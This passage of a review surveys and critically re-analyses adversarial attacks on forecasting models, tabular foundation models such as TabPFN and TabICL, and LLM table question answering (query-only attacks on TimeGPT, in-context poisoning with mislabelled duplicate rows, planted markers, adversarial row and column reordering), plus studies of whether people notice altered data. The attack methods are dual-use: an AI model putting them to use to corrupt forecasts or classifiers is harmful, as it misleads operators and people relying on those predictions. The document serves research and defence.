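maximise the sum of L over all windows containing t, subject to |pₜ| ≤ ε|vₜ|

where vₜ is the original reading. It computes the gradient for every window, adds up the gradients that belong to the same reading, and moves the reading by the sign of the total. It repeats this ten times, with momentum.

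In the table, the shared changes raise the three forecasts by a total of 3.4, while separate changes raise them by 6. In the middle of a long series, every reading's total is 0.3 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.0, so every reading goes up by 1. Each forecast then rises by 1, half as much as with separate changes, and the perturbation is a level shift instead of a zigzag. Su and colleagues' plots also show smoother perturbations from MI-TGAM than from the older attacks.

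The tests used data on electricity transformers (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic. The four target models were a multilayer perceptron (FreTS), a recurrent network (SegRNN), a convolutional network (TimesNet) and a transformer (iTransformer). Each model took 96 values as input and predicted the next 96, and the attacker could change every input value by up to 10%. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error (MSE) across the four models. For the last column, the attacker computed the perturbation on one model and used it against the other three.

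| Dataset | Best older attack | MI-TGAM | MI-TGAM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 8.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

Much of the average increase in error on the electricity data came from iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by 15% to 24%. Some perturbations reduced error. When Su and colleagues used MI-TGAM to compute perturbations on TimesNet and applied them to SegRNN's traffic data, SegRNN's error fell by 2.7%.

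The older attacks were at a disadvantage because the researchers made them obey the one-change rule by picking one of the contradictory values at random for each reading. In the middle of the invented series, that would raise a forecast by only a third of a megawatt on average, compared with 1 megawatt for the summed gradients. PGD was also limited by its random starting point and its ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. A reading that started at the wrong edge of the budget could get no further than its original value, which probably explains why PGD did worse than a single FGSM step.

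The most useful result may be that attacks do less damage when they must alter each reading the same way in every window that contains it. On the traffic data, with full access to TimesNet, gradient attacks that altered each window separately raised the error by 60% to 105%, while MI-TGAM, which keeps the windows consistent, raised it by 15%. Experiments that treat windows as independent may therefore overstate the damage from a tampered meter several times, though this comparison covers one model and one dataset. The overstatement is also smaller when windows overlap less. For example, a system that runs once a day on the past 96 hours uses each reading in only four windows.

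MI-TGAM isn't yet practical against a live feed. To choose the change for one hour, it uses every later window that contains that hour and the true values each window should predict. With 96 hours of input and 96 of output, the last of these values arrives 191 hours, or nearly eight days, after the reading. The method could alter a stored archive or estimate a worst case, but an attacker at a working meter would need to approximate it.

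### Choosing when to act

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack designed for live data. The attacker has white-box access to the model but sees only a fixed-size buffer of recent readings, and changes the input at selected moments.

The forecaster is a small convolutional network that predicts one step ahead. A second component gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value a stated share of the time. For an attack rate of 10%, INTARG attacks when the current interval is among the widest tenth of recent intervals. It uses FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum.

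The data were minute-by-minute power readings from one household (about two million readings) and from 25 houses in Austin, Texas, in the Pecan Street database. INTARG altered fewer than 10% of time steps and made the forecasting error up to 2.42 times larger on Pecan Street and 2.17 times larger on the single household.

These ratios compare forecast errors under INTARG with errors under an attack that acts about as often but ignores the interval, not with the errors of clean forecasts. Both errors cover only the attacked steps. A wide interval normally means that the model is unsure, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as high confidence. INTARG therefore picks moments when the forecast would probably have been poor anyway.

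This choice alone could produce a ratio above 2. Suppose the clean error is 0.05 at nine steps out of ten and 0.20 at the tenth, and an attack adds 0.03 wherever it acts. An attacker who picks only the difficult steps gets an error of 0.23. One who picks at random gets a root-mean-square error of

√(0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.23²) = 0.105

The first figure is 2.2 times the second, although the attack does the same harm at every step.

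The published errors fit this explanation. On Pecan Street, raising FGSM's budget from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the error at INTARG's chosen steps only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the error under the attack that ignored the interval rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Much of the 0.230 was therefore probably there before the attack. Confirming this would require the clean errors at the same steps, which the results tables don't include.

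INTARG also leaves the overlap problem open. Its description doesn't specify whether an altered reading stays altered when it appears in the next window.

### Steering by frequency

Instead of choosing the moment, *Fre-CW* changes how the attack measures closeness to its target. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, start from the Carlini-Wagner attack and replace its misclassification penalty with a forecasting error:

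time loss = ‖r‖₂ + MSE(f(x + r), y′)

Here r is the perturbation. They then add a loss based on the Fourier transform F, which splits a series into waves much as SFAttack's cosine transform does:

frequency loss = |F(x + r) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + r)) − F(y′)|

The first part keeps the altered input's mix of waves close to the original, and the second brings the forecast's mix close to the target's. If the forecast's daily cycle is too weak, the time loss spreads this fault over many hourly errors, while the frequency loss concentrates it in one wave. The attack minimises

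α · frequency loss + (1 − α) · time loss

and clips the input to the budget after each step. (One printed formula compares the forecast with the original forecast instead of the target, but the paper's algorithm uses the target.)

The experiments covered six datasets and two models, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. The attacker's target was a forecast 10% above the true future series. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) between PatchTST's forecast and that target for three of the datasets, so a lower value means a more successful attack.

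| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |

Fre-CW got closest to the target on every dataset with both models. But most of its gain over PGD usually came from the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, and adding the frequency loss reduced the distance to the target by only about 0.01 more on average.

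These figures are hard to interpret as harm because the target is close to the true values, so an attack can do well by correcting the forecast. If true demand is 1.0, the forecast is 0.7 and the target is 1.1, raising the forecast to 1.0 makes it exactly right and cuts its distance to the target from 0.4 to 0.1. On ETTh2, PatchTST's unattacked forecasts were nearly as close to the target (0.357) as to the true series (0.336). Fre-CW reduced the distance to the target to 0.250, so the altered inputs may have given better forecasts than the originals. The attacker would also need to know the future to set such a target.

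Feng and colleagues also ran an untargeted test, which does measure harm. On ETTh2, Fre-CW raised PatchTST's error from 0.336 to 0.552, and PGD raised it to 0.514. On ETTh1, PGD raised the error more, from 0.405 to 0.531, compared with 0.498 for Fre-CW. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe Fre-CW as outperforming the baselines.

### Forecasters built on language models

All these attacks need the model's gradients, at least for a surrogate. That is often unrealistic for commercial forecasters such as TimeGPT, which users can query only through a paid interface, as Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*. The input is easier to reach, since it often comes from smart meters and outside data feeds. (On a power grid, false readings may also have to get past state estimation, which cross-checks measurements against one another.)

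Researchers use the term "language-model forecasters" for several designs. TimeGPT and TimesFM use the architecture of language models but are trained on time series. LLMTime writes the values as digits and has an ordinary language model, such as GPT-4, continue the sequence. TimeLLM converts a series into a form that a text model can process.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked TimeGPT, LLMTime and TimeLLM using queries alone. Their target Y is white noise with the same mean and spread as the input, so a successful attack makes the forecast look random. The software queries the model on the original series x and again after adding a small random signal θ. It then estimates a gradient from the change in the loss:

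g = (loss at x + θ − loss at x) / θ

The altered series is x + ε · sign(g). The top of the fraction is one number, shared by all the readings, so the sign for each reading depends only on that number and on θ. If θ is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01), the perturbation can only be (ε, −ε, ε) or its exact opposite. As written, the method draws one random pattern of signs and uses the queries to choose between that pattern and its reverse. (The printed plus sign also moves the forecast away from the target, so it should presumably be a minus.)

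The perturbation was 2% of each dataset's mean. Liu and colleagues compared it with Gaussian noise of the same intensity, which separates the effect of the attack from the effect of simply disturbing the data. The table shows the change in MAE for six of their 40 model-dataset combinations.

| Model | Dataset | Clean MAE | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | Istanbul traffic | 0.779 | +11% | +56% |
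| TimeLLM | ETTh2 | 0.361 | −2% | +22% |
| TimeGPT | Weather | 0.043 | 0% | +65% |
| TimeGPT | Exchange rates | 0.368 | +12% | +51% |
| TimeGPT | Istanbul traffic | 1.201 | +0.2% | +1.4% |
| TimesNet | Exchange rates | 0.184 | +6% | +5% |

The attack increased the MAE more than noise did in 37 of the 40 cases, though often only slightly more. The paper reports a sharp rise in error for TimeGPT, but the rise was 5% or less on three of the five datasets. The budget of 2% of the mean may explain part of this variation, because it can be small or large compared with a series' normal movement. For a currency that trades at 1.50, the budget is 0.03, which is more than most exchange rates move in a day.

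Two later defences protect the same kind of forecaster. Ma and colleagues built a detector that compares forecasts from shortened versions of an input. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that repairs suspicious readings.

Zhang and colleagues used eight datasets to test a wider group of six foundation models, including TimesFM, which Liu and colleagues had left out. They ran PGD on four models whose gradients they could use, and SimBA on all six. SimBA is a query attack that adds one preset pattern at a time, keeps it if the error grows, and otherwise tries subtracting it. The table shows the lowest and highest increases in error across the datasets, as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled.

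| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM did by far the worst under PGD, and because its weights are public, an attacker could realistically use its gradients. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, although it uses less information about the model. This suggests that TimeMoE's low PGD figures are due to misleading gradients rather than robustness, and an attacker with full access could run SimBA instead.

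These averages come from attacks with large budgets, in which the attacker could change between a quarter and all of the readings, each by 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input. Variance is also a poor unit for a budget because the change it allows depends on the data's unit of measurement. If a temperature series has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, its variance is 4, and the smallest budget allows a change of 1 degree. If the same series is recorded in tenths of a degree, its variance is 400, and the same budget allows a change of 10 degrees. The main results don't include a comparison with random noise of equal size, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from the choice of perturbation.

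Zhang and colleagues found that the newest readings were the most sensitive, as in the invented model, where the latest value has the largest weight. They also found that a longer input can make an attack more damaging. When they extended the input from 128 readings to 512 and let PGD alter half the readings in each case, the forecasting error grew more than sevenfold, although the attacker could then alter 256 readings instead of 64. Su and colleagues found the opposite with SegRNN. Its error under attack fell as they lengthened the input from 48 readings to 120, even though the attacker could change every reading.

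## Attacks on models that read a whole table as input

The tabular models discussed so far learn from a dataset's training rows before classifying new ones. Foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL, skip this step because their developers have already trained them, mostly on synthetic tables. The user gives the model labelled rows, called the context, and an unlabelled query row, and the model predicts the query's label in a single pass. Researchers call this in-context prediction.

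Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFN's predictions closely follow a weighted vote, in which a context row's label counts for more if the model treats the row as similar to the query. TabICL behaves more as if it compared the query with each class's average.

Suppose a model assesses a loan application by giving weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 to three past borrowers who repaid and 0.1 to one who defaulted, so the vote for repayment is 90%. An attacker could alter the application so that the weights become 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, which would cut the vote for repayment to 40%. The attacker could instead relabel the first borrower as a defaulter, which would have the same effect. Relabelling resembles data poisoning, but it takes effect at the next prediction, without retraining.

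### Altering the query row

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) altered the query but not the context. They ran CAPGD and CAA on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data from the earlier CAA tests, again with a budget of 0.5. The loan data had 9 non-linear rules and the phishing data 14 rules. The attacker could see the model's weights and its context of up to 10,000 rows.

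The table gives the percentage of rows in the class of interest, such as phishing links, that each model classified correctly before and after CAA. The paper calls this robust accuracy.

| Model | Loans (LCLD) | Phishing links | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (version 2) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
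| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost. Djilani and colleagues conclude that they are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models. That is true in comparison with STG, a deep network that did much better on all three datasets and had also held up well in the earlier CAA tests. But on the loan data, the other four deep networks kept between 0% and 5.6%, less than either foundation model.

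As in those tests, a longer search reduced accuracy more. Running the evolutionary stage for 200 generations instead of 50 cut the foundation models' accuracy on phishing links by more than half.

Some of the damage from a large budget may have little to do with the attack's design. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compares a surrogate attack with random noise of the same size on network traffic data. At a budget of 0.05, the attack changed TabICL's answer 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At 0.50, noise changed the answer almost as often as the attack, with a difference of less than one point.

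### Foundation models as surrogates

A foundation model is a convenient surrogate because it needs no training on the attacker's data. Djilani and colleagues tested rows that CAA had altered to fool one model on another model. The table shows the percentage of these rows that random forests and XGBoost still classified correctly, so lower figures mean a better surrogate. "Other tree model" means XGBoost when the target is a random forest, and vice versa.

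| Dataset | Target | No attack | TabPFN | TabICL | Other tree model | Best deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Random forest | 64.6 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 39.2 | 6.5 |
| Loans | XGBoost | 67.9 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 10.2 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 95.9 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 78.8 | 76.3 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 97.4 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 46.6 |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 49.3 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 11.9 |
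| Intensive care | XGBoost | 80.4 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 72.3 | 60.8 |

The foundation models beat the other tree model in five of the six cases, but at least one deep network beat the foundation models in five. That comparison overstates the deep networks' advantage, because the best one varied from case to case and an attacker wouldn't know which to choose.

Keeping the context secret gives some protection. On the loan data, TabPFN's robust accuracy was about 60% before the attack. It fell to 9.2% when the attacker's copy of TabPFN had the same context, to 32.6% when the attacker drew a different context from the same data, and to 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the real context. Secrecy helped little on the intensive-care data, where robust accuracy fell from about 71% to 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9% in the same three cases.

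### Putting altered rows in the context as a defence

A defender can also change the context while leaving the model's weights fixed. Djilani and colleagues do this with a method they call adversarial in-context learning. It splits the context into five parts and attacks the rows of one part, using the other four as context. It then replaces those rows with their altered versions, keeps the original labels, and moves on to the next part. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original rows so that the changes stay within a budget of 0.3.

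The table shows robust accuracy against CAA. The last column is for a version of ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the weights instead.

| Model | Dataset | No defence | Context altered with CAA | Context altered with CAPGD | Weights adjusted with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Loans | 9.0 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN | Phishing | 25.2 | 69.4 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| TabPFN | Intensive care | 30.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 31.1 |
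| TabICL | Loans | 10.2 | 39.6 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| TabICL | Phishing | 20.2 | 75.6 | 31.0 | 22.6 |
| TabICL | Intensive care | 30.5 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 32.2 |

With CAA-altered rows in the context, the models classified far more attacked rows correctly, and they classified unaltered rows of the same class about as well as before. But the defence works best against the attack that produced its rows. With CAPGD-altered rows, TabPFN recognised 94.7% of phishing links under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. This contradicts the paper's statement that changing the context worked better than changing the weights in every case.

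### Corrupting the context

Biloš and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the context. In the condition they call hub poisoning, they flip the labels of the context rows with the smallest average distance to the others. For example, if five borrowers had loans of 2,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 18,000 marks and the table had no other columns, the 5,000-mark loan would be the hub. Such rows are close to many queries, so flipping their labels should distort many votes.

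Classification accuracy is the share of query rows labeled correctly, averaged here over 49 datasets with ten random seeds each. XGBoost trained on the same corrupted rows that TabPFN received as context.

| Condition | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.854 | 0.828 |
| Labels flipped on the most central rows | 0.828 | 0.782 |
| Labels flipped near the class boundary | 0.843 | 0.819 |
| A wrongly labelled row added at a class's centre | 0.855 | 0.827 |
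| Every value replaced by its rank in the column | 0.756 | 0.737 |

Hub poisoning lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and XGBoost's by 4.6, so TabPFN with a poisoned context was as accurate as XGBoost with clean data. Biloš and colleagues nevertheless argue that models which vote by similarity are uniquely sensitive to these flips. They base this on a smaller test with 24 datasets, in which TabPFN lost 3.9 points, TabICL 3.3 and an ordinary neural network 2.8. But XGBoost lost 4.8 points in the same test, which doesn't fit their argument.

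The result for ranks is also odd, because a tree uses only the order of the values in a column. Replacing values with ranks therefore shouldn't affect XGBoost if the context and the queries share one ranking. The software may have ranked them separately. A median income would then have a rank of about 400 among 800 context rows but about 100 among 200 queries, and this mismatch would make any model less accurate.

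An attacker often cares about the prediction for a single row rather than average accuracy. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced one random row, in contexts of up to 2,400 rows, with an exact copy of the query that carried the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one copy flipped an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none, so the false label caused the change.

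In TabPFN, the copy's own weight was rarely enough to change the prediction. When a single copy flipped a prediction, it had 31% of the weight on average. The share held by genuine rows with the wrong label rose from 11% to 45%, because the copy made the model treat those rows as more relevant.

Models that train on the poisoned rows can be just as vulnerable. Adding one copy flipped 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of CatBoost's (also a tree-based model), but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. But with a foundation model, the attacker can add the row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards.

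Tests of individual values can't detect this attack, since every value in the copy comes from the query itself. Average performance doesn't reveal it either, because the attack changed the models' AUC, a measure of how well they separate the classes, by at most 0.001 on other rows. Alparslan points out that a system could search the context for duplicates of the query before each prediction. Such a search would also flag some legitimate rows, because four of the 30 datasets contained duplicates of the queries before any attack.

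An attacker can also plant a marker that works for many queries. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the attacker sets a few columns to an extreme value in 10 of 2,000 context rows and labels those rows harmless. On one dataset of network traffic, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of malicious connections with the same marker as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. The marker is ten standard deviations above the column's average, so a simple range check should catch it. The attack never worked on XGBoost, but XGBoost had been trained on clean rows, so this doesn't show that it is more robust.

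By contrast, selecting genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the opposite class for up to 20% of the context barely changed accuracy. However, all three models classified these datasets almost perfectly, so the attack had few borderline cases to exploit.

### Changing only the order

General language models can also answer questions about a table, which they read as text, one row after another. Reordering the rows or columns changes that text without changing any fact in the table. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an attack called Adversarial Table Permutation (ATP), which searches for the order that most damages the model's answer.

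Trying every order is impractical. Eight rows and eight columns already allow 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements. ATP therefore lets rows and columns occupy several positions at once during the search. For two rows A and B, it might use

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second position | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first position then holds a blend of 80% of A's numerical representation and 20% of B's. Every row and column of this matrix must add up to 1, which the software ensures by rescaling them in turn. Because the shares can change gradually, the attack can follow a gradient. It solves

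maximise L(model's answer, correct answer) − λ(H(Dᵣ) + H(D_c))

where Dᵣ and D_c are the matrices for rows and columns. H is the entropy, which is zero when every share is 0 or 1, so this penalty pushes the blends towards a real order. After 20 steps, the software picks the order that best matches the shares, here A before B. The header row always stays on top.

Dong and colleagues removed questions that depend on order, such as those about the last row. Another language model, Gemini-2.5, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings. ATP requires gradients, so the GPT-4o results in the table come from an evolutionary search with 30 queries per question instead.

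| Model | Question set | Original order | One random order | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WTQ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FeTaQA | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

On WTQ and TATQA, a single random shuffle caused at least half of the damage, which means that much of the damage comes from losing the original layout. Table authors usually put names in the first column and related columns side by side, and a shuffle breaks up this arrangement. Reordering only the columns generally did more harm than reordering only the rows.

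A low score doesn't always mean that the model found the wrong answer. In the paper's example, Llama had to name the sports competition with the highest average attendance, which was 62,202. Given the reordered table, it copied out most of the rows and stopped at "62", so it may have reached its output limit.

A check that tests each value against a range, or each row against its formulas, can't detect ATP, because ATP changes only the order of the rows and columns. Every value and every row is still genuine, and once the rows and columns are matched to the original, the perturbation in each cell is zero. Sorting is a more promising remedy. If the system always puts columns in alphabetical order and then sorts the rows by their contents, every arrangement of the same table becomes the same text, so the attacker can't influence the order.

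Dong and colleagues suggest training on the worst orders, or writing out the table with a method based on randomised smoothing, but test neither. They do not propose or test sorting the table. Sorting would make the answers consistent but not necessarily right, because a model could do as badly on alphabetical order as on a random shuffle. An attacker who can also edit text could still move a column by renaming its header. Sorting would also destroy information in any table whose order means something, such as a ranking without a rank column.

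Models built for tables are less sensitive to order. Biloš and colleagues found that shuffling the rows never changed a prediction by TabPFN or TabICL, while shuffling the columns changed about 2% of predictions. They also found that setting TabPFN's weights for column position to zero stopped certain reorderings from changing its predictions, without lowering its average accuracy. A third model, Mitra, has no position information for columns and was about as accurate as the other two.

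## What people notice

When researchers show people altered records, the result depends on what they ask about:

- Tampering: does this record look as if somebody altered it?
- Difference: do these two records differ?
- Class: which class does this record resemble?
- Plausibility: would an expert accept this as a genuine record?

The same record can pass on some of these questions and fail on others. The table gives likely answers for four invented cases.

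| Altered record | Looks tampered with? | Differs from the original? | Still resembles its class? | Plausible to an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan of 2,384 marks becomes one of 4,606 | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| A loan's duration goes from 24 months to 31.3 | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A heart trace gains a faint ripple between beats | No, it looks like noise | Yes, side by side | Yes | Yes |
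| A healthy stranger's heart trace replaces a patient's | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers have sometimes asked people about class and then drawn conclusions about tampering.

### Clinicians and smoothed heart traces

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a neural network that sorts heart recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD left square-wave steps that no heart produces, so they built smoothing into the attack:

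x′ = x + (1/5) Σᵢ θ ⊛ Kᵢ

Here θ is the perturbation before smoothing. The operation ⊛ replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and Kᵢ is one of five bell-shaped sets of weights spanning 5 to 19 readings. PGD adjusts θ instead of the trace, so it searches for a perturbation that still fools the network after smoothing.

Smoothing a finished perturbation can undo the attack. In the invented pump trace, the FGSM step changed readings 3 to 8 by +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Averaging neighboring changes with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter turns them into +0.1, +0.05, 0, 0, −0.05 and −0.1. The zigzag disappears, but the score rises only from −0.28 to about −0.17, so the model still labels the pump faulty.

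The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then did two tasks.

In the first task, the clinicians looked at 250 pairs of traces, each an original and its altered copy, and decided whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs (98.6%), which suggests that the attack rarely changed the correct diagnosis. But a clinician who answered "same" every time would have scored 100%, and the task didn't test whether they would have diagnosed the altered trace correctly on its own. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the clinicians found only 1.4% of readings mislabelled, although they had compared pairs and not checked labels.

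In the second task, the clinicians tried to tell altered traces from originals, using 100 pairs for each attack. They identified 95% of the PGD traces and 62% of the smoothed ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the clinicians guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 24 in 100 smoothed traces and guessed correctly on half of the other 76. The same calculation gives 90 in 100 for PGD.

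Smoothing therefore made the changes much harder to see, but not invisible. Two people guessing on 100 pairs each would average 62% correct or better less than once in a thousand tries. Yet in the abstract of the published paper, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), Han and colleagues called the smoothed traces "invisible to human expert evaluation".

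Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, asked some people about differences between signals and others about the signals' class. Their attack follows the Carlini-Wagner approach but can replace the usual L2 distance with a smoothness measure, the variance of the steps between neighbouring values of the perturbation.

Fifty-seven online workers without medical training saw an original trace with two altered copies and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Each comparison got five votes. The smoothness version got most of the votes against the L2 version in 81% of 600 comparisons. This ranks the two methods but doesn't show whether either copy was hard to tell from the original.

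Three cardiologists judged class by diagnosing 48 shuffled traces, made up of 12 originals and three altered copies of each. Every cardiologist gave every copy the same diagnosis as its original. This included the L2 copies, even though Chen and colleagues say the L2 method can produce rows of small peaks that are almost impossible in a heart rhythm. The diagnoses therefore didn't distinguish between the two methods, although the online workers clearly preferred one.

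Chen and colleagues suggest this was because the cardiologists diagnosed the traces from the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the troughs. The cardiologists thought the subtle changes might be instrument noise, so they seem to have noticed something without suspecting an attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't arouse suspicion, but the cardiologists' task was to diagnose. Cardiologists asked to look for tampering might have examined the troughs more closely.

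### TSFool's 65 volunteers

Wang and colleagues, whose TSFool attack blends genuine series of the same class, showed plots of heartbeat data to 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60, in studies of seven questions each. In the first study, the volunteers saw the same altered series drawn over genuine series from its original class and over genuine series from the class the network had wrongly chosen. They picked the group it fitted better. The table shows the votes.

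| Altered series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original class | 20 | 13 | 55 | 37 | 47 | 55 | 31 |
| Wrongly chosen class | 41 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 28 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The original class got the most votes for five of the seven series and 57% of votes overall, although the vote on the seventh was close. For the first two series, most volunteers chose the same class as the network, which makes it less clear that the network was wrong.

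The number of series matters more here than the number of volunteers. If a coin toss decided the class of each of the seven series, at least five would get their original class in 23% of experiments. The study also included no unaltered series, so it's unclear whether the volunteers would have misclassified the first two even before the attack.

In the second study, the volunteers compared a TSFool series with a PGD series made from the same original and judged which one fitted the original class better. TSFool won all seven comparisons, with 87% of the votes. Its series had an average Camouflage Coefficient of 0.63, compared with 0.97 for PGD.

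Wang and colleagues conclude that the coefficient measures how imperceptible an altered series is in the real world. But in their example from this dataset, the PGD series is obviously distorted, so the volunteers may have preferred the smoother line. Comparing equally smooth series with different coefficients would distinguish between the two explanations.

Neither study asked the volunteers to spot tampering. A series can fit its class well overall and still have a suspicious patch.

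### Short videos of simulated machines

In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues came closer to asking participants about tampering, and did not show them the original for comparison. They attacked software that controls simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole, by changing the observations it receives. An illusory attack keeps the whole sequence of observations statistically close to normal, while two older attacks, SA-MDP and MNP, limit only the size of each change.

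Ten graduate students watched an introductory video of each machine without an attack, then 42 clips. Eighteen clips showed the pendulum for 100 frames each, and 24 showed the cart for 10 frames each. The students marked whether each clip showed the same system as the introduction. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose this wording to avoid hinting at a possible attack. The table gives the percentage of clips they marked as different.

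| Clips | Pendulum | Cart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| Illusory attack | 37.0 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SA-MDP | 96.3 | 66.7 | 81.4 |
| MNP | not possible | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The students marked clips with the older attacks far more often than clips with no attack, a difference large enough to detect even in a small study. They marked clips with illusory attacks about as often as clips with no attack.

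The study can't rule out that people have a modest ability to notice illusory attacks. The percentages correspond to 35 marks on 108 illusory clips and 37 on 108 normal ones. Even if every answer were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 percentage points fewer marks on illusory clips to about 11 points more. The true uncertainty is larger because the same few students gave all the answers.

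The published figures also contain errors. Ten students would have given 60 answers about the pendulum clips in each row, but 31.5% of 60 is 18.9, which isn't a whole number. The percentages fit nine students, who would have given 54 answers. The "standard deviations" published with them are always one third of the percentage, so they can't measure how much the students differed.

The students had seen each machine working normally only once. An engineer who watches the same machine every day might recognise unusual behaviour sooner or raise fewer false alarms.

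### Altered table rows

Attacks on tabular data have been based more on assumptions about what experts notice than on tests with experts. LowProFool, for example, relies on the assumption that an expert checks the important columns most carefully.

Ballet and colleagues reason that because an expert looks at a few columns to judge whether two applications belong to the same class, the expert would look for fraud in those same columns. But a column that hardly affects repayment can still reveal tampering. For example, an age of 58.6 might look wrong to a loan officer even if it doesn't affect their view of the risk.

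In other studies, the researchers judged the altered rows themselves. He and colleagues examined records for unrealistic changes, and Vitorino and colleagues inspected one network connection from each dataset. Neither group tested whether a loan officer or network analyst would notice an altered row, and neither did Ballet and colleagues. The claims in these papers that a row is realistic or imperceptible are based on a calculation or the researchers' own opinion.

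In *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, Dyrmishi (2024) surveyed 378 people about altered text and concluded that existing text attacks were impractical where people check the writing. Smaller studies had been too optimistic about the attacks, which suggests that proper tests can change the conclusion. Dyrmishi also generated altered table rows in the same thesis, but measured whether they followed the required rules, data quality, attack success and running time, not human judgement.

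The result for text may not apply to tables. Most fluent readers notice an odd phrase, but Ballet and colleagues point out that tables are harder to read and require expert knowledge. A direct test could give loan officers a mix of genuine and altered applications, without the originals, and ask them to flag suspicious ones. The number of genuine applications they flagged would show whether they were detecting the changes or just being cautious.

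### What makes a change easier or harder to notice

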